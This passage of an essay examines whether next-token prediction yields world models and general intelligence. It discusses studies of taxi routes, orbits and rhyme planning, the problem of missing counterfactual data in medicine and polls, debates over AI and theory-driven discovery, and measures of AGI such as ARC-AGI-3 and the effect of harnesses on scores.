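The researchers also tested whether the turns came from a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same junction, the same onward routes should be possible from there. A model trained on random journeys scored 100% on a measure of this when the researchers checked only the next turn, which is what it was trained to predict, but 50% when they checked longer continuations. The map implied by its routes contained streets that could not physically exist, and when forced to take detours, the model failed where a driver with a real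 map would not have.

Vafa and other colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a model on the paths of planets around their stars until it predicted future positions accurately. According to Newton, those paths follow from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, and worked out what law of gravity its answers implied. The law made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which part of the data they used. They concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb.

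This is a problem for the second premise as Sutskever uses it. A model can predict a planet's next position on a regular orbit by extending the curve of its path so far, without calculating any force. To predict well, a model must capture differences in the world at the level of detail that affects the data. Someone may want to know about a deeper level, such as the force, that the model didn't need to represent for the prediction task. Similarly, before Newton, Kepler's geometric laws predicted the planets' paths very well but didn't explain them and couldn't be applied to other problems.

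One reason to treat world models as a matter of degree is that it would be odd to say Kepler understood nothing about planets. In the Poggio Lab interview, the host described a scale proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. It runs from a lookup table, through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the solar system), to a full simulator. An orrery reproduces the planets' usual motions, but only a simulator can show what would happen if something knocked Saturn out of its orbit. The orbit model is at best an orrery. The Othello model trained on random games is closer to a simulator, since it also worked on boards that no game could produce.

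Agüera y Arcas replied that the real question behind this scale is how well a model generalises. He thinks language models plainly have world models of some kind. He also complained that critics treat a single failure as proof that a model has none, though nobody concludes this about a person who gets a brain-teaser wrong. His complaint is fair when critics rely on isolated examples, but Vafa and colleagues measured errors systematically and found a pattern.

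Agüera y Arcas's book bases the final step, from prediction to understanding, on functionalism, the view that what matters about a mind is what it does. On this view, an artificial kidney that does everything a kidney does is a kidney, whatever it is made of. He argues that scientists should likewise distrust any claim that something passes every possible test for a property and yet lacks it. Even if we accept this, two functions are equivalent only if they give the same outputs for all inputs, and ordinary tests cover a small fraction of those. The taxi models matched a driver with a map on most ordinary journeys but differed from one after a detour. Functionalism therefore gives us a reason to test models in unusual conditions, but it doesn't settle how well they will perform.

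### Planning in a large language model

The Othello, taxi and orbit models were small and learned from one kind of data. A large language model learns from text about almost everything, so a representation that helps it predict text on one subject has many more chances to help on others. A large model is also much harder to examine, because nobody can list all the facts it ought to represent.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and had it write the second. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, they found internal signals for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". A model that considered only the next word might have written most of the line before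 looking for a rhyme.

They tested whether the signals affected the output by interfering with them, as in the Othello work. When they suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a signal for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", so the planned word had shaped the words before it. Training that scored one token at a time had therefore produced a mechanism for planning several tokens ahead. This makes sense because the words in the middle of a line of verse depend on how it will end.

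The finding is evidence that a next-token predictor can plan, but it covers only a short plan in one kind of writing. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also chose cases where they expected to find something, so we can't tell from this work how much of a large model's behaviour depends on similar mechanisms.

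Sutskever has become more cautious about what prediction alone produces. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text. In November 2025, in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a fifteen-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

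He hadn't given up the older argument altogether, and still described training data as the whole world projected by people onto text. He partly blamed later stages of training, where companies may choose tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He clarified that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Systems have improved a lot since then, so his examples may be out of date, but his distinction between knowing many things and knowing them deeply still fits the evidence from taxi routes and orbits.

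### Must a capable agent have a world model?

The experiments show that some predictors contain world models, but not that predictors must contain them. *General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves such a requirement, but for systems that act rather than systems that predict text.

Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals, including ones that take many steps. If it fails only a limited amount more often than the best possible agent would, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works, meaning the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often.

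The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We let the agent choose between two goals: that the door opens at most k times in the next hundred presses, or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. As we raise k from zero, it eventually switches from "more than k" to "at most k", and the switching point shows roughly how likely the door is to open. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

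The theorem applies only when the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that stay the same. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. An agent that is optimising only for the immediate result of its next action may not need a world model. The theorem shows that someone could work out a world model from the agent's choices, not that the agent stores the model in one place or in a form that people could recognise.

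Under the theorem, a system that can reliably achieve a wide range of long-term goals must have captured how its environment works. The main difficulty for the argument about text is that it is disputed whether predicting text makes a system that competent. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the taxi models failed after detours, since a system without a consistent map should be expected to fail at some goals of that kind.

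### Brains as predictors

Some scientists and philosophers think the human brain is itself a prediction machine. Agüera y Arcas traces the idea back at least to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the brain's outer layer, the neocortex, constantly predicts what it is about to sense. If someone moved the handle on your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, although you had not been consciously thinking about it. On Hawkins's account, you notice because your brain had predicted where your hand would meet the handle.

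The philosopher Andy Clark developed a fuller version in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). He describes a brain in which higher levels send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower levels mainly send back the errors. In this account, perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensations, corrected by those errors. The theory partly fits the anatomy, because a large share of the connections in the cortex run from higher levels back to lower ones.

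The neuroscientist Karl Friston gives the idea a mathematical form. He proposes that living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise is defined as −ln p(s) and p(s) is the probability of a sensation s under the organism's internal model. A language model's loss has the same formula, with tokens in place of sensations. Because the brain can't calculate surprise directly, Friston suggests that it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.

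If these theories are right and human brains only predict, then prediction can produce understanding, because people do understand things. The familiar argument that language models can't understand anything because they only predict would then fail.

Even if brains understand by predicting, it does not follow that every good predictor understands. Brains are also made of cells, but not everything made of cells can think. The brain's prediction task also differs from a language model's. In Friston's theory, an organism can reduce its surprise either by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true, as when someone who is cold puts on a coat. In pretraining, a language model can only improve its predictions of text that people have already written, and cannot test them by acting and observing the result.

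The theories are far from settled. Critics of Friston's version object that it can describe almost any behaviour as reducing surprise, which is the triviality objection again. Felin and Holweg, who study how firms make decisions, deny that human cognition is prediction from data at all.

Even on the predictive view, a brain has to do more than predict. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that the point of having a brain is to predict the possible futures that different actions would lead to, and then pick the better one. To do that, a brain needs some way of ranking futures. Friston builds the ranking into the predictions by assuming that an organism expects to be in the states that keep it alive. A language model has learned what people write about good and bad outcomes, but the objective of predicting text doesn't make any of those outcomes better or worse for the model.

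## What past data leave open

A person or machine choosing between actions has to predict what each would lead to. Past records show what followed the actions people took, but not what would have followed the alternatives. A model can therefore predict very accurately what usually happens and still be a bad guide to what to do. The claim that machines can replace human judgement assumes that training can make their predictions good enough, and what counts as good enough depends on the question they are used to answer.

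### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) distinguish two kinds of decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, which a good weather forecast provides. An official considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, and a forecast doesn't help with that.

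They put the difference into a formula. Let X be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, meaning how good the result is for the person deciding. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. Only this term matters for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X is zero. But an umbrella is useful only if it rains, so the size of this term depends on Y, and the decision requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the change in the outcome that the action causes, multiplied by the value of that change. A rain dance has only this term, if we ignore the time and effort it takes, and estimating the term requires evidence about cause and effect. The formula assumes that the person deciding already knows the payoffs.

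Their real example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gets little benefit from the operation. Kleinberg and colleagues used earlier insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 43.5% of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest. (That figure is from their table of results. Their text gives 56%, which doesn't fit their other numbers.)

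They estimated that replacing the riskiest tenth of patients receiving these operations with other eligible patients at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, and the forecast alone doesn't settle whether that is fair.

This is an umbrella problem only because of how the researchers set it up. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused. If they had asked whether surgery lengthens or shortens lives, they would have needed to know how long the same patients would have lived without it.

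### The pneumonia model

Some decisions seem to need only a forecast even though the action changes the outcome. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with one of the project's systems, which learned readable rules from patient records. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

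Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that relied on a rule treating asthma as a sign of lower risk would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one set of records, the best network ranked a patient who died as riskier than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it but could not inspect the networks for similar patterns nobody had noticed. They therefore chose the simpler model for use with patients.

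Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up separate risk scores for each fact about the patient and for a few pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect every score. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared. It too scored asthma as lowering the risk of death, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. An expert could repair the model by deleting or changing the asthma score.

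The usual test of a model, on patients kept out of training, does not expose this error, because those patients received the same kind of care as the training patients. The asthma rule makes predictions more accurate for both groups, so removing it would probably lower the test score a little. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, called the unrepaired model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but choosing a treatment requires knowing what would happen if the care changed.

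The repair required knowledge that wasn't in the records. Medical experts supplied it in this case, but a system that had also learned from medical textbooks might have done so too. The case therefore shows a gap in one set of records and doesn't establish a limit on what machines in general can learn.

### Why a larger sample may not help

Econometricians, who develop statistical methods for economics, call it an identification problem when the available kind of data could not settle a question even with an infinitely large sample. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that identification problems are a test case for claims that machines will surpass human intelligence.

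Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with the same illness. Its doctors gave treatment A to 600 of them, of whom 420 recovered, and treatment B to 400, of whom 240 recovered. The recovery rates are 70% and 60%, so A looks better. But the clinic wants to know how many of the 1,000 would have recovered if everyone had received A. That share is

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × m

where m is the proportion of the B patients who would have recovered on A. Nobody observed m. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer lies between 42% and 82%. The same calculation for B gives a range from 24% to 84%. As far as the records show, either treatment could be much better than the other.

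With a million patients in the same proportions, the ranges would be exactly as wide. The width of each one is the share of patients who did not receive that treatment, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that share. To narrow the ranges, the clinic needs either a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing outcomes:

| Assumption about patients who did not get the treatment | Recovery if everyone got A | Recovery if everyone got B |
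|---|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% | 24% to 84% |
| Their recovery rate would be within 10 percentage points of the observed rate | 66% to 74% | 54% to 66% |
| Their recovery rate would equal the observed rate | 70% | 60% |

The assumption in the second row is just strong enough to show that A is at least as good as B. But nothing in the clinic's records supports the figure of 10 points. If the doctors gave B to the sickest patients, the success rate for those patients on A might have been far below 70%. A stronger assumption gives a more precise conclusion, but there is less reason to believe that conclusion. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

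If every asthmatic patient in the pneumonia records went to hospital, their death rate at home could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Election polls can leave a range almost as wide. Dominitz and Manski discuss a US poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled responded. With no assumption about the rest, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Bail decisions leave a similar gap in the data, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

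The clinic might get around this problem by recording more facts about each patient, such as age, weight and blood tests, rather than adding more patients. It could then compare A patients with similar B patients. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that such comparisons become more trustworthy as researchers record more background facts. Dominitz and Manski reply that this may be true in some settings but has no general basis. For example, if doctors chose B for patients who looked frail but nobody recorded frailty, no amount of other information would make up for the omission.

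A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives more weight to shorter programs, so it would favour some values of m over others even with no data about m. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. In the clinic, the simplest assumption is that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, but the same assumption about asthmatic patients would have been dangerous.

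### Whether machines have an advantage

Dominitz and Manski expect machines of the current kind to be no better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. They reason that published machine-learning research treats missing data much as statisticians long have, by dropping incomplete records or filling the gaps with values that resemble the observed ones. They found no machine-learning work that reported ranges like those in the table. They also complain that the field considers the quantity of data but gives very little attention to its quality. They concede that a new form of AI might one day find an approach that no human can now imagine.

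Dominitz and Manski's mathematics shows only that neither a machine nor a doctor can learn m from the clinic's records alone. It doesn't settle which of them would propose better assumptions. Dominitz and Manski answer that question by looking at the methods in published papers, not by giving people and machines the same problem and comparing the results. A language model with access to the doctors' notes could start as a careful human analyst would, by looking for the reasons they chose B. The identification problem limits what anyone, human or machine, can predict from past records, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer human judgement.

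The clinic could get better data by running a randomised trial, assigning each new patient's treatment by coin toss. The two groups would then differ only by chance, and the recovery rate in each would be a fair estimate for everyone. In practice, some patients drop out or don't take the treatment, and their missing outcomes bring back a smaller version of the problem. To get trial data, someone has to intervene instead of only observing.

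### The argument from theory

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that people have an advantage over AI because they know which interventions to try. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI predicts from past data, so it mostly imitates what people have already said and done.
2. Genuinely new ideas often go against the existing data.
3. People can hold such ideas because they reason from theories about what causes what, and a theory suggests experiments that produce new data.
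4. Therefore AI cannot replace human decision-making under uncertainty.

To support the first premise, they compare how children and language models learn. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. At that rate, it would take about 1.8 million years to hear the 13 trillion tokens used to train a large model of early 2024. This is good evidence that children learn language differently from models. But the comparison concerns the amount of training, and a model that needs far more examples might still develop an ability that goes beyond imitating them.

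For the second premise, they introduce the term "data-belief asymmetry" for a mismatch between what someone believes and what the data support. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. When the Wright brothers took up the problem, inventors had been failing to build powered aircraft for decades, and some had died trying. The gliders the brothers built in 1900 and 1901 produced less lift than the brothers had calculated from published figures. They then built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of many small model wings, and used the results to design a better glider. In December 1903 they made their first powered flights.

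This history is good evidence for the third premise, because the Wrights used their ideas about why aircraft failed to decide what to measure. It is weaker evidence for the second premise. Birds are heavier than air, and people had made many glider flights by the 1890s, so some of the data already suggested that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

The Wrights also did not have to believe that they would succeed. If an experiment costs $1,000 and success would be worth $1 million, it is worth running whenever the chance of success is above 0.1%. A system whose estimates strictly follow the evidence could therefore select an idea for testing even when it rates the idea as probably wrong. Success stories like the Wrights' are also a biased sample, because people remember the unlikely beliefs that turned out to be right more than those that also defied the data but were wrong, such as the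 belief that a perpetual-motion machine could work.

Felin repeats the argument in a published debate, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), using a thought experiment he developed with Holweg. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific text that existed. They say it would reject Galileo's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, because most of its training text contradicted it. But the text would also have included the work of Copernicus and Kepler and Galileo's own reports of his telescope observations. The thought experiment can't settle the dispute, which is about whether a model would go with the majority or judge the minority's arguments to be stronger.

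Felin also describes a way to test this. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models called Ranke-4B only on books and newspapers from before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. The test is whether a model reaches ideas that people published after its cutoff. A clear success would count strongly against Felin, but failures would be weak evidence about the largest current systems because these models are small.

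### Replies to Felin and Holweg

In *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig*, Rosco Hunter (2024) disputes the claims that AI can't hold unorthodox beliefs and can't form causal theories. He asked the model Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it answered no. When he told it to answer as a creative scientist looking for unexpected theories, it speculated that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. He concludes that a suitable prompt can get a model to go beyond the known facts.

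It can, but unsupported claims are easy to produce. The Wrights' belief was valuable because it came with reasons that led to measurements, while the speculation about tables led to none.

Hunter's stronger reply is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and a model that can learn to predict the next appropriate word could learn to predict the next appropriate action. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a system can't generate new knowledge about its environment if it can't act on it, so their disagreement is about whether predictive training can produce a good experimenter.

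Simple experiments don't need a theory. Web companies use software that shows visitors one of two versions of a page at random and records which version sells more. This measures a causal effect, as in a rain-dance problem. But people usually choose the versions and decide to judge them by sales.

In the 2026 debate, the strategy researcher Felipe Csaszar replies to Felin that humans also learn only from past experience. He thinks AI can reach new ideas by generating a huge number of options and testing them, as chess and Go programs do.

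McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that language models favour patterns that are frequent in their training text, and that the usual methods of picking each word rarely produce an unlikely one. He concludes that these models cannot currently make scientific or strategic breakthroughs.

A low probability of success on each attempt matters less when a system can make many attempts and check the results. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts. Without a reliable check, though, the valid proof can't be told apart from thousands of invalid ones. More attempts don't help if the chance on each is zero, so McBride's argument would have to show that it is zero or close to it. A new idea can also consist of common words and familiar steps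 in an unfamiliar order.

Csaszar accepts that the check is the main difficulty. He says that strategy has mostly lacked a clear measure of success, and that AI will learn strategy only if researchers create one. As evidence, he cites *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model more highly, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. This evidence has the same weakness, because the ratings measure how good the plans looked to investors, not whether they would have made money. The study itself lists the risk that models trained on past data will reproduce conventional strategies.

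### Proofs and experiments

Mathematics is the best place to look for new results from AI, because a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and that the result is new and worthwhile.

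If a model that learned from past proofs can prove results nobody had proved before, Felin and Holweg's first premise is too strong, at least for mathematics. But we would learn little from this about the identification problem, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on an unobserved outcome.

Biologists often need new observations. Laboratory tests can show what an enzyme does, regardless of whether a person or a machine first suggested studying it. To find out whether a model contributed a new idea, someone independent would have to compare what the researchers told the model with its output. Without that comparison, a discovery made with a model's help is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries by itself.

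Even a system that is good at designing experiments can't always run the one it needs. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Dominitz and Manski give the example of climate science, where there is only one climate history, and several models fit it reasonably well but forecast different amounts of warming. Business strategy often has a similar problem, because a company that enters a market never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed out.

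## What general cognition means and how systems measure up

The argument that machines can replace human judgement depends on their having general cognition, the ability to handle a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about whether any machine has this ability, partly because they measure it differently and partly because "general" has two meanings.

### Many uses and general ability

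Economists call a technology general-purpose when people find uses for it across the whole economy, as they did with electricity. Machine learning fits that description. Engineers have used the same training loop to build spam filters, route finders and programs that read medical scans, but each of those programs does one job. General cognition is an ability of a single system, so the wide use of machine learning doesn't give it to any of these programs.

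Commercial value doesn't measure general cognition either. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered counting an AI as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit, a test that a sufficiently popular translation program would pass.

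### Narrow objectives and broad abilities

A narrow training objective can produce broad abilities. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and among our ancestors these included planning, learning and working out what other people wanted. A brain that can do those things can also do algebra, even though algebra had no effect on reproduction until very recently. Next-token prediction might work similarly, since abilities that help with many kinds of text can also help with tasks that never came up in training.

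But the comparison shows only that this can happen. Selection for reproduction has also produced millions of species that can't do algebra. Evolution also differs from language model training in two important ways. First, evolution had no examples of general cognition to copy, whereas models learn from text written by people who have it. Learning from such text probably makes broad ability easier to acquire, but it also makes imitation harder to rule out. Second, evolution shapes genes, and each person then learns most skills during life. Training sets the parameters that hold a model's skills, and those parameters normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

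Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that LaMDA, the model that had surprised him in 2021, could write a short working function that wasn't in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a term the user had just defined. He concluded that the rest was a matter of scale and adjustments. Those abilities were minimal, though. Researchers need a measure to determine how general a system is, because a short list of surprising successes doesn't show it.

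### Average success over all environments

*AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which researchers infer from task performance. Any measure of general ability must therefore specify which tasks count and how to combine the results.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most abstract answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that observes, acts and receives rewards. Their formula is

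Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

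One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game where a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn almost nothing in this game or nearly any other, so its total score is very low despite its excellent chess. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward so far.

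Some weighting is unavoidable. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that, without prior knowledge, every statistical learning method does equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible patterns in data. So nothing, including a person, can be general in the sense of doing well everywhere.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think that intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Dominitz and Manski reject this appeal to simplicity, as they do when dealing with missing data. The weighting also has the odd consequence that skill at running a hospital would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a program that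 describes a hospital would be very long.

The measure has no pass mark, but an agent scores badly if it misses regularities in many simple environments. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method can find the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

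### Efficiency in learning new skills

*Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child can do less but may learn faster. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills from limited experience.

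ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system fails if it can't learn a skill that people can, or needs much more experience to learn it. By this standard, a machine that plays perfect chess after a billion practice games has shown very little general intelligence.

### A battery of human abilities

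Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of results on mental tests. They divide cognition into ten abilities, give each a weight of 10%, and adapt tests designed for people. Their results for two OpenAI models, each ability marked out of 10, were:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
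| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On this account, any substantial gap is a failure, even if the system is superhuman at everything else. The overall score can hide such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares averages that penalise weak abilities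 to different degrees. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, would be zero because at least one score is zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also fails to specify whether good answers to prompts are enough or whether the system must act on its own initiative.

### A common factor

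Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with a general factor, or *g*, which is the single number per person that best accounts for the correlations. If scores on different tests were unrelated, there would be no general factor and, on this account, no general intelligence to measure.

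AI models show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that models' scores on various tests rise with the computing power used in pretraining. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, which rose from 126 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A common factor in models' test scores is weak evidence that any one model is general. The factor describes differences between models, so it can't show what they all lack. If every model scores zero on a test of storing memories, that test has no effect on the correlations. The factor may also reflect little more than the size of each developer's budget.

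Single scores also depend on which tests are used. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the same month Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth in Arena's overall ranking, which uses blind votes by users. On Arena's list for web-page programming, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth.

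### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of Chollet's account. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and comes with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on harder levels. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize reserves for its own evaluations, and another 55 for a competition.

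The scoring rewards learning from few actions. On each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical human player takes by the number the system takes, then squares the result (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If people need 40 actions and the system takes 80, it scores 25% for that level. If it takes 400, it scores 1%, even though it has solved the level. A very low total can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failure to learn.

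When the test came out in March 2026, frontier models scored 0.26% and people scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's launch post (2026). A later revision of the research paper raised the best model result to 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% on another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second set-up, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The human players were about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. Instead, it found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has figured out how a game works.

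Action efficiency doesn't account for computing power, so a system can use actions efficiently without using computing power efficiently. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players at most about $18 a game. Contestants in the public competition face much tighter limits. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 for a system that ran on one graphics processor for up to nine hours without internet access. The system's score isn't directly comparable with Astra's because the games and conditions differed.

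### Where the ability lies

The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls what information the model retains between requests and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations to fit within the model's input limit.

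| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting without it. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

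Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses tells the model the rules of a game, so the extra points came from better access to its own earlier work. The model itself seems able to work out the rules, but its ability to keep using what it has worked out also depends on its memory. A person who forgot everything after each move and had only a page of notes to rely on would also play worse, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't reason.

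Besides preserving memory, a harness can let a model write and run code. In a third set-up, Astra used this ability to build maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If a harness contains advice on how to play, part of the credit belongs to the people who wrote that advice. A fair comparison of models uses the same harness for each, and on that basis Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

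Whether the help matters depends on the question. An employer who wants a job done can judge the model and the help together. ARC Prize asks whether the model has general intelligence, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree, since they say that using a long working memory to make up for missing long-term memory is a "contortion" that hides a weakness.

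### Hard mathematics and long tasks

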